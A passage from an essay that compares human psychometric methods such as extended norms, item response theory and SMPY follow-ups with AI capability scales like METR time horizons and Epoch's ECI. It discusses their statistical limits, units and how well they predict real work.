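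For that reason engines mostly play other engines, and those games can't show where engines stand relative to people. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Engine ratings are tied to human ratings through older, weaker programs that sometimes lost to people, and through a chain of engine matches since. This link also assumes that a 200-point lead over another engine means the same thing against a person, which hardly any current games can test.

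Chess itself is becoming too easy for the engines. Lewis points out that the best programs would nearly always draw with one another from the normal starting position, so tournaments start them from unbalanced ones. This separates the engines, but it may reward a somewhat different skill. The ratings are a good guide to which engine is stronger, but a rating of 3,600 shows little about how far engines have pulled ahead of people, beyond the fact that people practically never win.

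Ratings based on people's votes are also limited by what the voters can judge. If voters can't tell which of two mathematical proofs is correct, they may choose the clearer or longer one, so a model that gets better at mathematics may not get a higher rating.

### Extending a table and extending a curve

Extended norms use points that a child has already earned, and scoring a model on tasks it attempted can extend an AI scale in the same way. A 270-hour horizon estimated from a suite with five tasks of 16 hours or more is closer to Terman's correction, which gave children credit for harder tests they never took.

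Some estimates predict one scale from another. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon among the models that METR had measured. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models could do 30- to 40-hour tasks. Small errors in such a rule grow quickly. A 30-point gain means a 64-fold longer horizon at five points per doubling, but a 32-fold longer one at six.

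Extended norms depend on a scale that measures the same ability at every level, a norm group, units that keep their meaning, and questions near the level of the person tested. Their weak point was the norm group, which included almost no one at the top. AI scales have difficulties with all four conditions.

### Whether people and machines find the same things hard

A scale for both people and models assumes that what is hard for one is hard for the other. The time horizon relies on this assumption because it measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human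 time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This is a form of differential item functioning. The SAT-M's questions kept nearly the same order of difficulty across two age groups, but models and people have much less in common than seventh-graders and high school students. A single general factor summarises people's results on IQ tests and models' results on benchmarks quite well, but Lewis expects it would work much less well if people took the benchmarks and models took the IQ tests.

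The strength of that factor also depends on who takes the tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that results on different tests correlate only when the questions' difficulties spread the test-takers out. Almost any set of benchmarks will correlate strongly across models that range from very weak to very strong, but the same benchmarks may correlate weakly among the five best.

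### A dozen test-takers and 42,000 questions

AI systems have no population from which to draw a norm group. A percentile among models would change with how many models each company released. Item response theory doesn't require percentiles, and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends it partly because it can compare systems that have answered different questions. But researchers still have to estimate every question's properties from the available answers.

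Human testers usually have many people and few questions. Benbow and Wolins, for example, had about 16,000 students and 59 questions. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by contrast, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI models and 41,871 questions. They designed a neural network to estimate the models' abilities and each question's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and highest possible success rate.

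Splitting the questions into two halves and ranking the models on each half gave exactly the same order. With most of the older methods, the two rankings disagreed on one of the 66 pairs of models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because several weak models were deliberately included, and they are easy to tell from strong ones.

They also found a ceiling. Some questions had a difficulty of only 1 on their scale, while the best models had abilities above 3. On the Rasch curve, such a model would answer these questions correctly at least 88 per cent of the time.

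Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true values. They took question properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated answers under three common models of item response. Across 18,000 combinations of conditions, they then tried to recover the original values with four estimation tools, including a neural network of the type Zhou and colleagues used.

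The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal curve. Both conditions are common with AI data, because a few companies make most of the leading models and their abilities cluster. The study also aims to identify how many models a trustworthy analysis needs, so it doesn't rule out the approach. But its results mean that the statistics are least dependable for a handful of new models at the top, where people most want them.

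*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that item response theory can give two models different ability estimates even if each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. This can happen when their mistakes fall on questions with different discriminations. A developer who expects the score to reflect the share of correct answers may find this hard to accept, even when the estimates are sound.

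### No natural unit

Lewis argues that these scales can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of ability, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only 1.3 doublings. At five ECI points per doubling, a steady gain of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings a year, so the horizon grows about sevenfold every year. Plotted over time, much the same results form a straight line on the index and a steeply rising curve on the horizon.

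Lewis thinks the curve may be steep partly because of how long people take on harder questions. A somewhat harder question can take a person several times as long, so human working time could grow exponentially while difficulty rises in equal steps. A child who has learned the multiplication tables and goes on to earn a doctorate in mathematics can solve problems that would once have taken thousands of times as long, but few people would call the adult thousands of times better at mathematics.

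The ECI's units come from the curve that Epoch uses to convert scores into capability, just as IQ units come from the normal curve. Another curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. Lewis regards this as a minor problem for the general trend and worries more about which benchmarks go into the index. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, and many test mathematics, coding and reasoning, in which newer models are particularly strong.

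This matters for claims that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear speed-up on several measures in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. Lewis suggests the change in benchmarks may have produced some of the speed-up, though he doesn't consider his evidence conclusive. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed has a similar weakness, because it holds only if a point on the index represents the same improvement now as in 2024.

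The argument is strongest against treating any one number as a measure of general ability. Hours of work have a practical meaning even if they aren't units of ability, because employers pay for hours. Lewis accepts that doubling the length of task a system can do could reasonably count as doubling its usefulness. Researchers can then treat the time horizon as a claim about economic output and check it.

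### What higher scores forecast

SMPY's follow-ups took decades, but an equivalent study of AI models could take weeks. Researchers would give several models with known scores the same real work, and judges would mark the results without knowing which model produced them. Nobody has yet published such a study on SMPY's scale, but some partial substitutes exist.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated success of its coding agents on the tasks its own researchers set them:

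| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates roughly doubled as benchmark scores rose, so the general order of the scores also holds outside the benchmarks. If the typical task lengths in the two rows are three and six hours, fitting a curve like METR's to these rates gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes.

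Two success rates a month are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam gets a similar figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google's internal work. He calculates that estimates from the ECI are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and concludes that real-world horizons at 80 per cent success are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict.

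Some of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers who don't know the project. Naam says an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, so a 40-hour benchmark task might take such an expert four hours. For the 50 per cent horizon, that could explain most of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's working week and 2 hours 20 minutes, but it can't explain the larger gap at 80 per cent. Real work also includes vague instructions and faulty tools, which benchmark designers try to remove.

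OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. If staff began to give them harder tasks of the same length, the agents improved more than the table shows.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of them, including the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of an ordinary job. Because all six models missed the pass mark, it can't show whether those with higher ECI scores came closer to it.

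Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding is only one step in making a product people want, and the other steps didn't speed up as much. The study compared work with and without AI, not models with different scores, so it can't show whether a higher score at the top of a scale leads to more releases.

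Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model were more optimistic, estimating in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

### Does an uneven profile defeat the human methods?

The human methods carry over to AI in several respects. Strong models tend to do better than weak ones across very different benchmarks, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. METR's time horizons and Epoch's ECI scores agree quite closely, although the two organizations calculate them differently. AI systems also have advantages as test-takers, because a tester can run the same model hundreds of times and it doesn't get tired or remember the previous attempt.

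The strongest objection is that a model's abilities can be far more uneven than a person's. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. These tasks surely differed in length as well as kind, so the percentages exaggerate the unevenness somewhat.

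METR found a similar split in November. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks use the same kind of problem. A single benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a model will do on work that a program can't check.

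People also have uneven profiles, as the gifted children's WISC-V results showed. But people's abilities correlate because of how brains develop, and this limits how uneven most profiles can be. The correlation between a model's abilities depends partly on what its developer chose to train it on, which can change with the next release.

One strong ability can also make up for a weak one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Two models may get the same score on a benchmark, one by reasoning and the other by recalling similar problems. If the next task is unlike anything in the training data, only the model that reasoned will solve it.

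When two of a child's scores differ widely, an examiner can report them separately, and AI evaluators can do the same. They could report a time horizon for software tasks that can be checked automatically and a separate measure for work that needs judgment. The two would be harder to show on one chart, but each would cover a narrower range of abilities and so come closer to meeting the conditions for extended norms.
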